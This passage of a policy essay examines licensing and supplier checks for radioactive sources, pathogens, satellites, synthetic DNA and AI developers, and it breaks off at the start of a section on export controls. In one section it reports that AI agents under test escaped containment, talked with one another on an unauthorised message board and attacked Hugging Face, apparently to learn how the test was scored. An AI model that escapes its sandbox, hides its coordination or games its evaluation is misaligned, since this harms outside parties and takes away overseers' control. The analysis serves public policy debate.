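Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to find flaws in metal welds. The main security worry is a "dirty bomb", which would use ordinary explosives to scatter the material, forcing people to evacuate and clean up the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses users of these materials, except in 40 states that do most of the licensing themselves under agreements with the NRC. An international system sorts quantities of radioactive material into five categories. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, a person who handles a category 1 quantity without shielding is likely to suffer permanent injury within minutes. A category 3 quantity could do the same after several hours.

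*Nuclear Security* (2007) describes the first test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Its investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper and applied for a licence for each. The NRC granted one a licence after about four weeks, without visiting. Two suppliers then agreed to sell that company enough material to reach category 3, well above the licence's limit, but the investigators did not buy it. They had sent the other application to Maryland, where, according to later NRC testimony, a licensing officer decided to visit the company first. It had no office, so GAO withdrew the application.

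The NRC suspended its licensing programme while it looked for a remedy. NRC (2007) then promised that every new applicant for this kind of licence would receive a visit or have to attend a meeting. It also argued that the danger was small, because the bomb GAO had described would expose people to about as much radiation as a CAT scan.

GAO tried again in 2015 with three fictitious companies, each with a rented, empty space. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), two of them failed to get a licence because officials looked closely at the business during a site visit. The official handling the third accepted its assurances and granted the licence, and suppliers agreed to sell it enough material to reach category 2. The NRC then trained officials to be more sceptical. Since 2019, its guidance has required them to visit every unknown applicant in person.

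For the third test, GAO bypassed the regulator and sent forged licences directly to sellers. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers each shipped a category 3 quantity. The investigators refused both deliveries, so the material stayed under the control of the shipper or the seller. A foreign seller checked the licence with the state regulator, which recognised the forgery and told the FBI. No US rule required that seller to check, and it lost a sale by doing so.

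Five applications and three purchases are too few to give a reliable success rate. The investigators had no reason to fear prison, so they could persist where a real group might have given up. But they used only public information and had no help from inside the government. Three of the five applications failed because of a site visit or the prospect of one, which is encouraging because any regulator could adopt site visits.

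The NRC has not closed the gap that the third test exposed. Sellers must verify a buyer's licence for categories 1 and 2, but for category 3 they can obtain a copy instead. In December 2022, NRC staff proposed a rule requiring verification for category 3 as well. The commissioners split two to two, and the NRC ended the project with a Federal Register notice in April 2024. GAO still listed both of its recommendations as open in March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on making licences harder to forge, and expected to finish it in early 2027.

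The deadlock stems from a disagreement about what counts as harm. GAO estimates that a dirty bomb made with a category 3 quantity could cause hundreds of deaths during the evacuation and billions of dollars in costs. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved a smaller quantity and cost $156 million. The NRC bases its security requirements only on prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with much larger quantities. By that definition, stricter checks create extra work for sellers with little benefit. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts property damage as well as deaths.

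### Select agents and the anthrax letters

Biology's nearest equivalent is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. It covers several dozen organisms and toxins, including the causes of anthrax, plague and Ebola. Public and private laboratories must register before they possess, use or transfer a listed agent, with narrow exemptions, such as one for hospitals that find an agent in a patient's sample. Inspectors visit the laboratories, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. This registration works as a licence, because officials can refuse it and knowingly possessing a listed agent without it can lead to five years in prison.

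The list leaves out many organisms that can kill, including HIV, the causes of tuberculosis and malaria, and the natural form of the virus that causes COVID-19. Hospitals and researchers handle these organisms constantly, so listing them would burden thousands of harmless laboratories. A private laboratory that takes no federal money and keeps only unlisted organisms therefore does not have to register with any federal biosafety programme. It still has to follow the ordinary rules on workplaces, waste and buildings, and it needs a certificate if it tests patients' samples.

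The programme began after a small scare in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria from a commercial collection. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misleading the seller, and he received probation. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring controls on transfers of dangerous organisms. In 2002, after the anthrax attacks of the previous year, it extended the registration requirement to possession.

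In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

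If the FBI was right, stricter registration would not have prevented the attack, because Ivins worked with anthrax legitimately at a government laboratory. Radioactive materials present the same problem. GAO reports that in April 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, intended to release their contents at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff. A licence shows that an organisation has a legitimate use for a material, but someone still has to monitor the people who handle it.

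Regulators disagree about how closely to monitor people who have access to dangerous materials. After the anthrax case, the select agent programme began requiring laboratories to assess continually whether people with access to the most dangerous agents were still suitable. The NRC, by contrast, now proposes in *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) to drop the background check that people with unescorted access must repeat every ten years. It says these repeat checks have never led a licence holder to withdraw anyone's access. That could mean the checks are useless, or that people who expect to fail leave before they are rechecked. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. Under the proposal, sellers would still have to verify licences for Category 1 and Category 2 material.

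### Reedley and Las Vegas

Jia Bei Zhu ran Universal Meditech, a company in Fresno, California, that imported faulty COVID-19 tests from China and sold them as American products. In mid-2022, a customer sued and obtained a court-ordered inspection of the premises. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, the inspection found laboratory animals and refrigerators with pathogens and toxins stored in juice and soda containers. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley, a nearby town of about 25,000 people, and renamed it Prestige Biotech.

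Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, discovered the new site by accident in December 2022. According to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026), a foul smell and a garden hose led her to a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside, she found about 1,000 mice, vials with labels such as "HIV" and "Malaria", refrigerators with labels including "Ebola", and workers packing pregnancy tests.

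Local officials struggled to get federal help. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that the FBI declined to investigate and that CDC staff hung up on officials until their congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. The CDC disputed this account and told Newsweek that it had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own. KVPR (2023) reports that 14 agencies took about 76 days to clear the hazards.

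The CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels on the vials, but nobody tested the contents, so the label "Ebola" is weak evidence that the virus was there. The House committee criticised the CDC for not testing samples with COVID labels, noting that SARS-CoV is a select agent. But SARS-CoV caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, and a different virus causes COVID-19.

The House committee and prosecutors gave competing explanations for what Zhu was doing. The committee pointed to more than $1 million in unexplained payments from Chinese banks and saw no obvious motive, even a criminal one, for running the laboratory. Prosecutors said that federal agencies had traced the animals and pathogens to a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests in Fresno and had found no risk to humans. The prosecutors' explanation fits the rest of the business better, but their reassurance about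 the risk is weaker because no one tested the vials.

In May 2026, a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts. Nine were for wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, two for distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one for lying to the Food and Drug Administration. None concerned the laboratory or its contents, as Reedley's city manager pointed out in ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that the court will consider his motion for a new trial on 16 November 2026 and that sentencing is scheduled for 14 December.

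No federal law appears to have forbidden the laboratory itself unless it held a listed agent, and nobody established that it did. Local authorities could act against hazards in the building, and the county health department applied for a warrant to remove them. These powers are a poor substitute for a licence because someone has to notice the hazard first. Thirty years after Harris bought plague bacteria, prosecutors were again using fraud law against a man whose biological materials had caused the alarm.

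The second laboratory came to light while Zhu was in jail. On 9 January 2026, a house cleaner told the FBI that she and a colleague had become seriously ill after entering a garage in Las Vegas, according to KTNV's *Police source describes falling 'deathly ill' after entering garage*. Nobody has shown that the garage's contents were the cause. Police and FBI agents searched the house on 31 January and found more than 1,000 samples. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that property records link the house to Zhu through a company registered under one of his aliases. In February, KTNV's *Who is Ori Solomon?* reported that tests on the samples were still under way.

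Prosecutors charged the property manager with illegally possessing guns and improperly disposing of hazardous waste (hydrochloric acid). KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped* reports that the gun charges were later dismissed, though prosecutors can refile them. The state waste charge remained. As in Reedley, none of the charges was for running an unlicensed laboratory.

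Zhu and his associates had earlier tried and failed to license a medical laboratory elsewhere in Las Vegas. Investigators believe they may have moved materials from that site to the house. If so, the refusal stopped them from opening the laboratory but left them in possession of the materials.

Costa and a colleague responded to Reedley in October 2025 by introducing the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025, which would require distributors of highly pathogenic agents to keep a logbook. This is a supplier check rather than a licence for laboratories. Investigators could use the records to find unusual buyers. That would be an improvement, because no monitoring system exists to reveal other unknown laboratories, according to a sponsor's House speech published by GovInfo. But a logbook would not cover organisms that a team collected from patients or from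 nature.

In February 2026, Costa and five other representatives asked for an immediate hearing (Office of Rep. Jim Costa, *Central Valley Congressman Costa Calls on Congress*, 2026). A Senate version of the bill followed in March (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*). Both versions were still in committee as of June 2026.

### Swarm Technologies

Zhu's laboratories escaped attention because nobody was looking for them. By contrast, Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked its regulator for permission to launch four communications satellites, each about the size of a paperback book. American satellite operators need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also considers the risk of collisions in orbit. In December 2017, the FCC refused Swarm's request because it doubted that tracking systems could reliably follow such small objects.

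The satellites went into orbit a month later on an Indian rocket. Swarm had booked their place through Spaceflight, an American company that arranged shared launches. When a rocket launches under an American licence, the US government reviews its payloads and checks whether they have the necessary permits, but this launch was outside that system. Spaceflight said its customers were responsible for obtaining their own licences.

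The FCC investigated and settled with Swarm in December 2018. Swarm paid $900,000, admitted the unauthorised launch and agreed to report future launches to the FCC in advance. The penalty was a modest deterrent, at less than 4% of the $25 million Swarm raised from investors the following month. Michael O'Rielly, an FCC commissioner, thought the amount was probably too small to deter others but expected the bad publicity to do so.

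Launch companies have since become the more important checkpoint. The FCC warned the industry in 2018 that operators needed authorisation before launch, and launch brokers reportedly began asking customers for proof of it. Checking for a licence before launch is much better than going to court afterwards, because few companies can put a satellite into orbit and a fine cannot remove one that is already there.

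Critics of licensing can also fairly point out that the FCC's original refusal may have been too cautious, and that a company that obeyed it would have lost time to less scrupulous rivals. Swarm had fitted its satellites with devices to make them easier to see on radar. The FCC later accepted that trackers could follow satellites of this size, and in October 2019 it licensed Swarm to launch 150 of them. But the FCC had to decide before it had that evidence, and waiting for it did little harm compared with what a collision could have done.

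### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are in a similar position to launch brokers. A biologist sends a sequence, and the company returns the physical molecule. Before production, the company screens both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff examine any worrying match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason for the order.

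Many large companies voluntarily screen DNA orders as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. Screening costs money and false alarms delay harmless orders, so a company that screens carefully may lose business to one that does not. Screening also depends on the customer's reputation. The horsepox team bought its DNA from a commercial supplier, and a careful seller might well have approved an order from established virologists at a respected university.

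In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 providers by ordering DNA from a dangerous virus. Thirty-six supplied it, which shows that screening was weak across the industry. Making the virus would also have required considerable laboratory skill, so the test does not show that a criminal could have done it. The providers did not break the law by filling the orders.

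AI may make screening harder, because a design model can propose a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that existing screening software missed many such designs. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been toxic. Still, defenders found and repaired this weakness before anyone is known to have used it.

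The US government tried to strengthen screening by attaching a condition to research funding. A White House framework published in April 2024 was due to require federally funded scientists, from April 2025, to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened both orders and customers. A privately funded team could have ignored the requirement, but companies that wanted federally funded customers would have had a reason to screen everyone.

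An executive order of 5 May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. It also asked for a plan to deal with research the government does not fund. The deadline passed without a replacement, which left sellers unsure what the government would require. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would legally require sellers to screen, whoever their customers were.

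UK government guidance published in October 2024 asks companies to screen orders but does not require them to. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place binding duties on sellers, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it. As of late 2026, none of the three appears to have a law in force that requires every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders.

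Even a duty on all sellers would not cover every way of obtaining DNA. Some laboratories can make short pieces of DNA on their own benchtop machines instead of ordering them. The 2024 framework tried to address this by including the machines' manufacturers. But if these machines become cheap and capable, their sale could be the last point at which anyone checks the customer.

### Why some checks held and others failed

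A licence gives a regulator the most control when the team needs something scarce. Making the radioactive materials used in industry generally requires a reactor or an accelerator, and reaching orbit requires a rocket. Few small teams have either, so they have to deal with a supplier. Pathogens are much harder to control in this way because many can be found in nature or in patients. But scarcity is little help if the supplier does not check for a licence, as when Swarm got its satellites onto a rocket without one.

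Suppliers also need a quick way to check whether a permit is real. Two sellers accepted GAO's forged licences, while the one that contacted the regulator discovered the forgery. Such a check takes little effort, and the regulator does not have to find the small team itself.

Suppliers are more likely to verify a buyer's licence if they risk a penalty for not doing so. A seller that transfers a category 2 quantity without verifying the buyer's licence breaks the law and could lose its own licence. The two sellers in GAO's third test broke no specific rule on verification, and neither did the DNA providers. This comparison is only suggestive, because GAO never tried to buy category 1 or 2 quantities and so did not test the stricter rule. Nobody is known to have detonated a dirty bomb, but that could be because few people have tried rather than because the rules work.

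Supplier checks can stop more buyers if suppliers report suspicious customers as well as refusing them. Suppose that nine in ten sellers check properly and that a buyer cannot tell which ones do. A buyer who approaches ten sellers has a 65% chance of finding at least one that does not check properly (1 − 0.9^10). If every careful seller also alerts the police, and the police act at once, the buyer succeeds only if the first seller is careless, and the chance of that is 10%. Real investigations are slower, but the FBI's intervention in GAO's third test shows how a single report can end an attempt.

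Data centres could check their AI customers in the same way, but most AI work has no official permit for them to verify.

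## Licensing AI developers

In the United States and the European Union, a company can train a powerful AI model and publish it without asking permission, so data centres have no permit to check. Legislators have instead required developers to publish information, report accidents or pay for audits, and most of these duties apply only to the largest companies. China comes closer to licensing, because companies must pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. That requirement does not cover a team that uses its model only in private.

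### What counts as a licence

A true licence lets an official refuse work before it begins. People also use "licensing" loosely for registration, disclosure and audits, which don't give a regulator that power. When a developer registers, the regulator learns who it is and who owns it. Through disclosure, the regulator and the public learn what the developer is willing to say about its model. An audit adds a check by an outsider.

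The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combines all three duties but does not require prior approval. It sorts developers into three tiers:

- Anyone who has trained a general model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new model by the time it is deployed. They must also tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
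- A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must also register every year, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows that plan.
- A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough, with a report at least every six months.

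The bill would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration. Registration differs from a licence because the official who keeps the register would have no power to refuse a developer that files truthfully and pays the fee. The verification organisations that carry out inspections would need a licence.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Violators would risk penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. This roughly reverses a licence, since the work is lawful until an official finds a reason to stop it. For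 an order to work, the official also has to learn of the model before anyone publishes its weights.

A government that wanted to require licences would have to decide which activities needed one. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, identifies three stages: setting up the chips, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. He argues that licensing only deployment would leave gaps, because someone could steal a model during training.

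It would also miss a team that never gives its model to anyone else. The five-person company described earlier could use its hacking model in-house for years without deploying it in this sense. The licensing system might affect the company only when it rents chips from a data centre, and only if the operator's licence required the operator to question customers who rent as few as 64 chips.

### From the 2023 proposals to today's laws

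The idea of licensing AI developers attracted wide attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also said new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator.

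In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, with licences as one option. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced models.

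None of these proposals became law. In California, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have imposed direct safety requirements instead of licences, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. One of his reasons was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to achieve similar goals through transparency and reporting. Newsom signed SB 53, but it has the same compute threshold, so it also leaves out smaller models.

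New York and Illinois followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies independent audits as the bill's main difference from the California and New York laws.

In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would forbid developers from deploying a model above 10^26 FLOP unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan produced a draft much longer than the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced the following month. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's main duties would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act replaced this revenue threshold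 with the tiers above.

Trahan has since started rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him, since her party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027.

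Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a scheme much closer to a true licence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that every AI company would need a public charter and have to renew it every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on the rest. High-risk systems would also need to pass tests in an isolated government facility before release. Jayapal published this as a framework in October 2026 and has not yet introduced a bill.

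| Law or proposal | What triggers it | Main duties | Does it cover a 20-person company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties on general models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the weights | Only if it trains or heavily modifies a model of that size; lighter duties start lower |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report on each model, report incidents; larger firms publish a safety framework | Basic duties only, and only above 10^26 |
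| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Appears to follow California's two triggers | Safety framework, incident reports, registration | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed by the legislature) | Appears similar to California and New York | Similar, plus independent audits | Almost certainly not |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP; higher tiers by revenue and spending | Reports for all; registration and audits for higher tiers | Lowest tier only, and only above 10^26 |
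| FRONTIER Act rewrite (no published text) | No reported change to the thresholds | Adds duties on AI that helps build AI | Probably as above |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP | Take part in federal tests before deployment | Only above 10^26 |
| Jayapal's charter framework (not a bill) | Being an "AI company", which it does not define | Obtain a charter; approval for high-risk systems | Yes |

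Rules that apply only above 10^26 operations would not cover most small teams, because renting the chips for one such training run would cost about $190 million. The FRONTIER Act would treat even a small company with that much money lightly, because a large developer must meet both the spending and the revenue tests. A laboratory that spent $1 billion before it had any customers would stay in the lowest tier.

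Of the laws in force, the EU's covers models trained with the least compute. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the 100-chip training run described earlier is about three times that size. Its developer would have to document the model and publish a summary of the training data, although developers who release their weights under an open licence are exempt from some of these duties. The Commission can also apply the strictest duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP if it considers the model dangerous enough.

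Under a separate rule in the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training run. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 70 times what the five-person company used to train its model to break into networks. The company would therefore not take on the provider's duties under this rule, however much more dangerous the model had become. Reaching the threshold would cost about $6 million to $8 million in rented chips, and a team that only wants to stop a model refusing requests doesn't need to spend that much.

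The American texts are less clear about modified models. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning much as SB 53 does, so probably neither covers the five-person company. If a court disagreed, the company could have to report incidents to the government within 72 hours under the federal bill and face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The vetoed SB 1047 was clearer. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, one version covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 600 times what the company used.

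### The case for leaving small teams out

New capabilities usually appear first in the models that take the most compute to train, so the largest developers will probably be the first to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Testing their models therefore gives a government the earliest warning, and time to prepare defences or write further rules before smaller teams catch up.

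Large developers are also easy to find. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that the June draft's $500 million revenue test would have covered. A small agency could get to know a handful of companies like these, which have offices it can inspect and money to pay fines. It could not do the same for thousands of start-ups, most of which will never build anything dangerous.

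Compliance costs also burden small companies more. An audit that costs $500,000, a hypothetical but plausible figure, would take 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion on AI, but half the budget of a start-up with $1 million. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A supporter of SB 53, in an analysis for the California Legislature, likewise points out that the companies it covers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

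An incident in July 2026 supports the decision to start with the largest developers. While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

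METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says that a human who did the same might have committed a series of white-collar felonies.

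OpenAI is one of the most closely watched AI companies in the world. It had its own safety staff, and SB 53 already required it to publish a safety framework. Its agents still broke into another company, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it. Few small teams could afford to run so many agents on such capable models, so a legislator with limited time and money has good reason to regulate companies like OpenAI first.

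But the incident is weak evidence that small teams are safer. People know about it because Hugging Face noticed and OpenAI had the staff to investigate. If a five-person company's agent broke into the systems of a less alert victim, the break-in might never be traced to the company. The incident also suggests that disclosure rules do little to prevent accidents, even at the companies they were written for. The FRONTIER Act would count "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, but the developer would report it only after the break-in.

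### How the exemption wears out

The case for an exemption weakens as training gets cheaper. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. At October 2026 prices, the richest small teams could then just about afford it, and the American laws in the table would probably not apply to them. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that additional legislation may be needed at that point.

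SB 53 at least provides for a yearly review of its definitions. The FRONTIER Act would be harder to adapt. It tells a Commerce Department official to review the thresholds every two years and set them where they best cover the models that pose catastrophic risk, accounting for improvements in algorithms and hardware, but the official may only raise them. If cheaper training made models below 10^26 FLOP dangerous, the official could say so, but Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

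The bill could also stop states from extending their own AI safety duties to small developers. It would prohibit states from placing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, this clause is aimed at laws like California's, New York's and Illinois's. The rewritten version would reportedly override only less strict state laws, which would leave states much freer to act.

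Lower compute thresholds would still not cover narrow scientific models, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to models designed for general use. A model that only designs proteins is exempt even if its training takes more than 10^26 FLOP. This definition exempts a lot of harmless science, but also some of the models that worry biologists most.

A legislature could instead base the licensing requirement on what a model can do. The rule would then still cover dangerous models as training costs fell, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the rule applied. The team that built the model may be the only one that knows it exists. A careless team might never run the test, and a malicious one would have no reason to report the result.

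Jayapal's framework avoids the problem by covering every AI company, but its requirements would weigh heavily on small ones. It calls for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on the board, as well as an independent chief safety officer. The five-person company would have almost as many overseers as staff. Jayapal could reduce these requirements for small companies when she turns the framework into a bill. She would also have to define an "AI company", and a group of volunteers who publish weights might not count as one.

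### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of licensing often compare it to the approval of new drugs. A company tests a drug on animals and then on people, and the FDA uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell call this "approval regulation", meaning mandatory testing combined with a veto. Companies test more thoroughly because they want to avoid a refusal, and the regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results to make its decision.

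To approve AI models the way drugs are approved, a regulator needs a clearly defined product. A drug molecule stays the same from one trial to the next, so doctors can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI model can behave differently after being fine-tuned or connected to new tools, which makes it hard to say when it has become a new product. A regulator that required approval for every change would receive more applications than it could handle, but if no changes needed approval, a team could train an approved model to do what the original refused to do.

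The regulator also has to know who is making the product. Drug companies come forward because they need patents and want insurers to pay for their medicines. The leading AI developers are also well known. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that cheaper training and better ways of modifying existing models could bring in many smaller organisations, which would be less able to test and report rigorously. Companies that deploy someone else's model often lack the expertise to test it properly, or the inside information about how it was made.

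Measuring the risk is harder still. Doctors know that a new drug may damage the liver and have standard tests for it, but AI testers have no comparable list of possible harms, let alone their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. Some models may also behave better during a test than in use.

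Even a well-funded regulator has trouble making companies do what they promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies after five years. Banking regulators supervise more closely, but US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. No similar body of examiners exists for AI. A regulator could learn about very large training runs from chip suppliers, but this would not reveal a small team's fine-tuning.

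Drug companies also have a reason to follow the rules that many small AI teams lack. A company with several medicines in development will need the FDA's approval again, so a reputation for cheating would hurt its later applications. An AI team with a single project has much less to lose. And a drug that the FDA rejects usually goes unused, whereas someone can steal and run an AI model that has failed its review.

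Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Federal drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Approval before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug worked became compulsory only in 1962. Scientists developed much of the necessary statistics and pharmacology during those decades. AI regulators could learn in a similar way from registration and incident reports. But a catastrophe may happen while they are still learning, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

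This history is more encouraging about licensing large developers than about licensing small teams. Better tests would help a regulator decide whether OpenAI may release its next model, but the regulator would still need another way to learn that five people had altered an old one.

### Whether licensing is feasible or effective

In a 2023 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licensing altogether. They argue that malicious developers will ignore the requirement, so a government would have to monitor data centres to catch them. People who want radioactive material for a bomb would ignore the law too, but honest sellers can still refuse them. Data centres could likewise refuse unlicensed developers, though this would only stop teams that need a data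 centre.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the monitoring to become increasingly intrusive as costs fall. They point out that training a program to recognise images with the same accuracy became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, so the problem may be worse than the image-recognition example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also estimate that Falcon, one of the best open-weight models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over two months. A government that wanted to catch every run of that size would have to watch many ordinary customers.

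Licensing only the largest training runs would need much less surveillance, because there are few of them and they are hard to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this might be more feasible, but they think it would delay dangerous systems by a few years at most. They may well be right, though even a short delay could save many lives if hospitals used it to prepare for an engineered virus or software companies to fix security flaws.

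They add that the knowledge needed to build language models is already widespread, since several groups have published their full code and methods. Licensing cannot make that knowledge secret again, but a government could still restrict chips, so this objection is strongest where a team needs few chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main concern is that licensing would let a few companies control AI. If thousands of applications use the same model, they share its security flaws. Job applicants could be rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same tool. The owners of a few popular chatbots would have great influence over what people can say and perhaps what they believe. Some of this concentration could happen without licensing, because the most advanced models are so expensive to build. Licensing also doesn't have to limit the number of companies. The United States, for example,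 has thousands of chartered banks. But an expensive application process would still favour companies that can afford lawyers, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to count this as a disadvantage.

Exempting small companies, as most of the laws in the table do, would reduce that burden on newcomers. But it would also limit what the licence can achieve, because it would leave unlicensed the teams that Narayanan and Kapoor think a government could not catch. A legislator therefore cannot fully answer both of their objections.

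Critics also see the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. OpenAI and Microsoft both called for some form of licensing in 2023, and both could have afforded it much more easily than a new competitor. Their interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine the details of any proposal, but it does not show that licensing is a bad idea. The charge of capture also fits poorly with disclosure laws that burden only the largest companies, since their smaller competitors are exempt.

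Capture can also happen later, if auditors come to depend on the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act would require verification organisations to show they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding sources. The Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year. These rules are sensible, but very large developers would still choose and presumably pay their own auditors. An auditor who wanted to keep a client might be reluctant to report that the client's safeguards were inadequate.

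## Export controls on chips, models and software

In June 2026, two of the world's most capable models went offline within hours of the US government sending an AI company a letter under export-control law. Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, that law lets officials refuse permission in advance, but only when something crosses a border or a foreigner is involved.

### How the controls work

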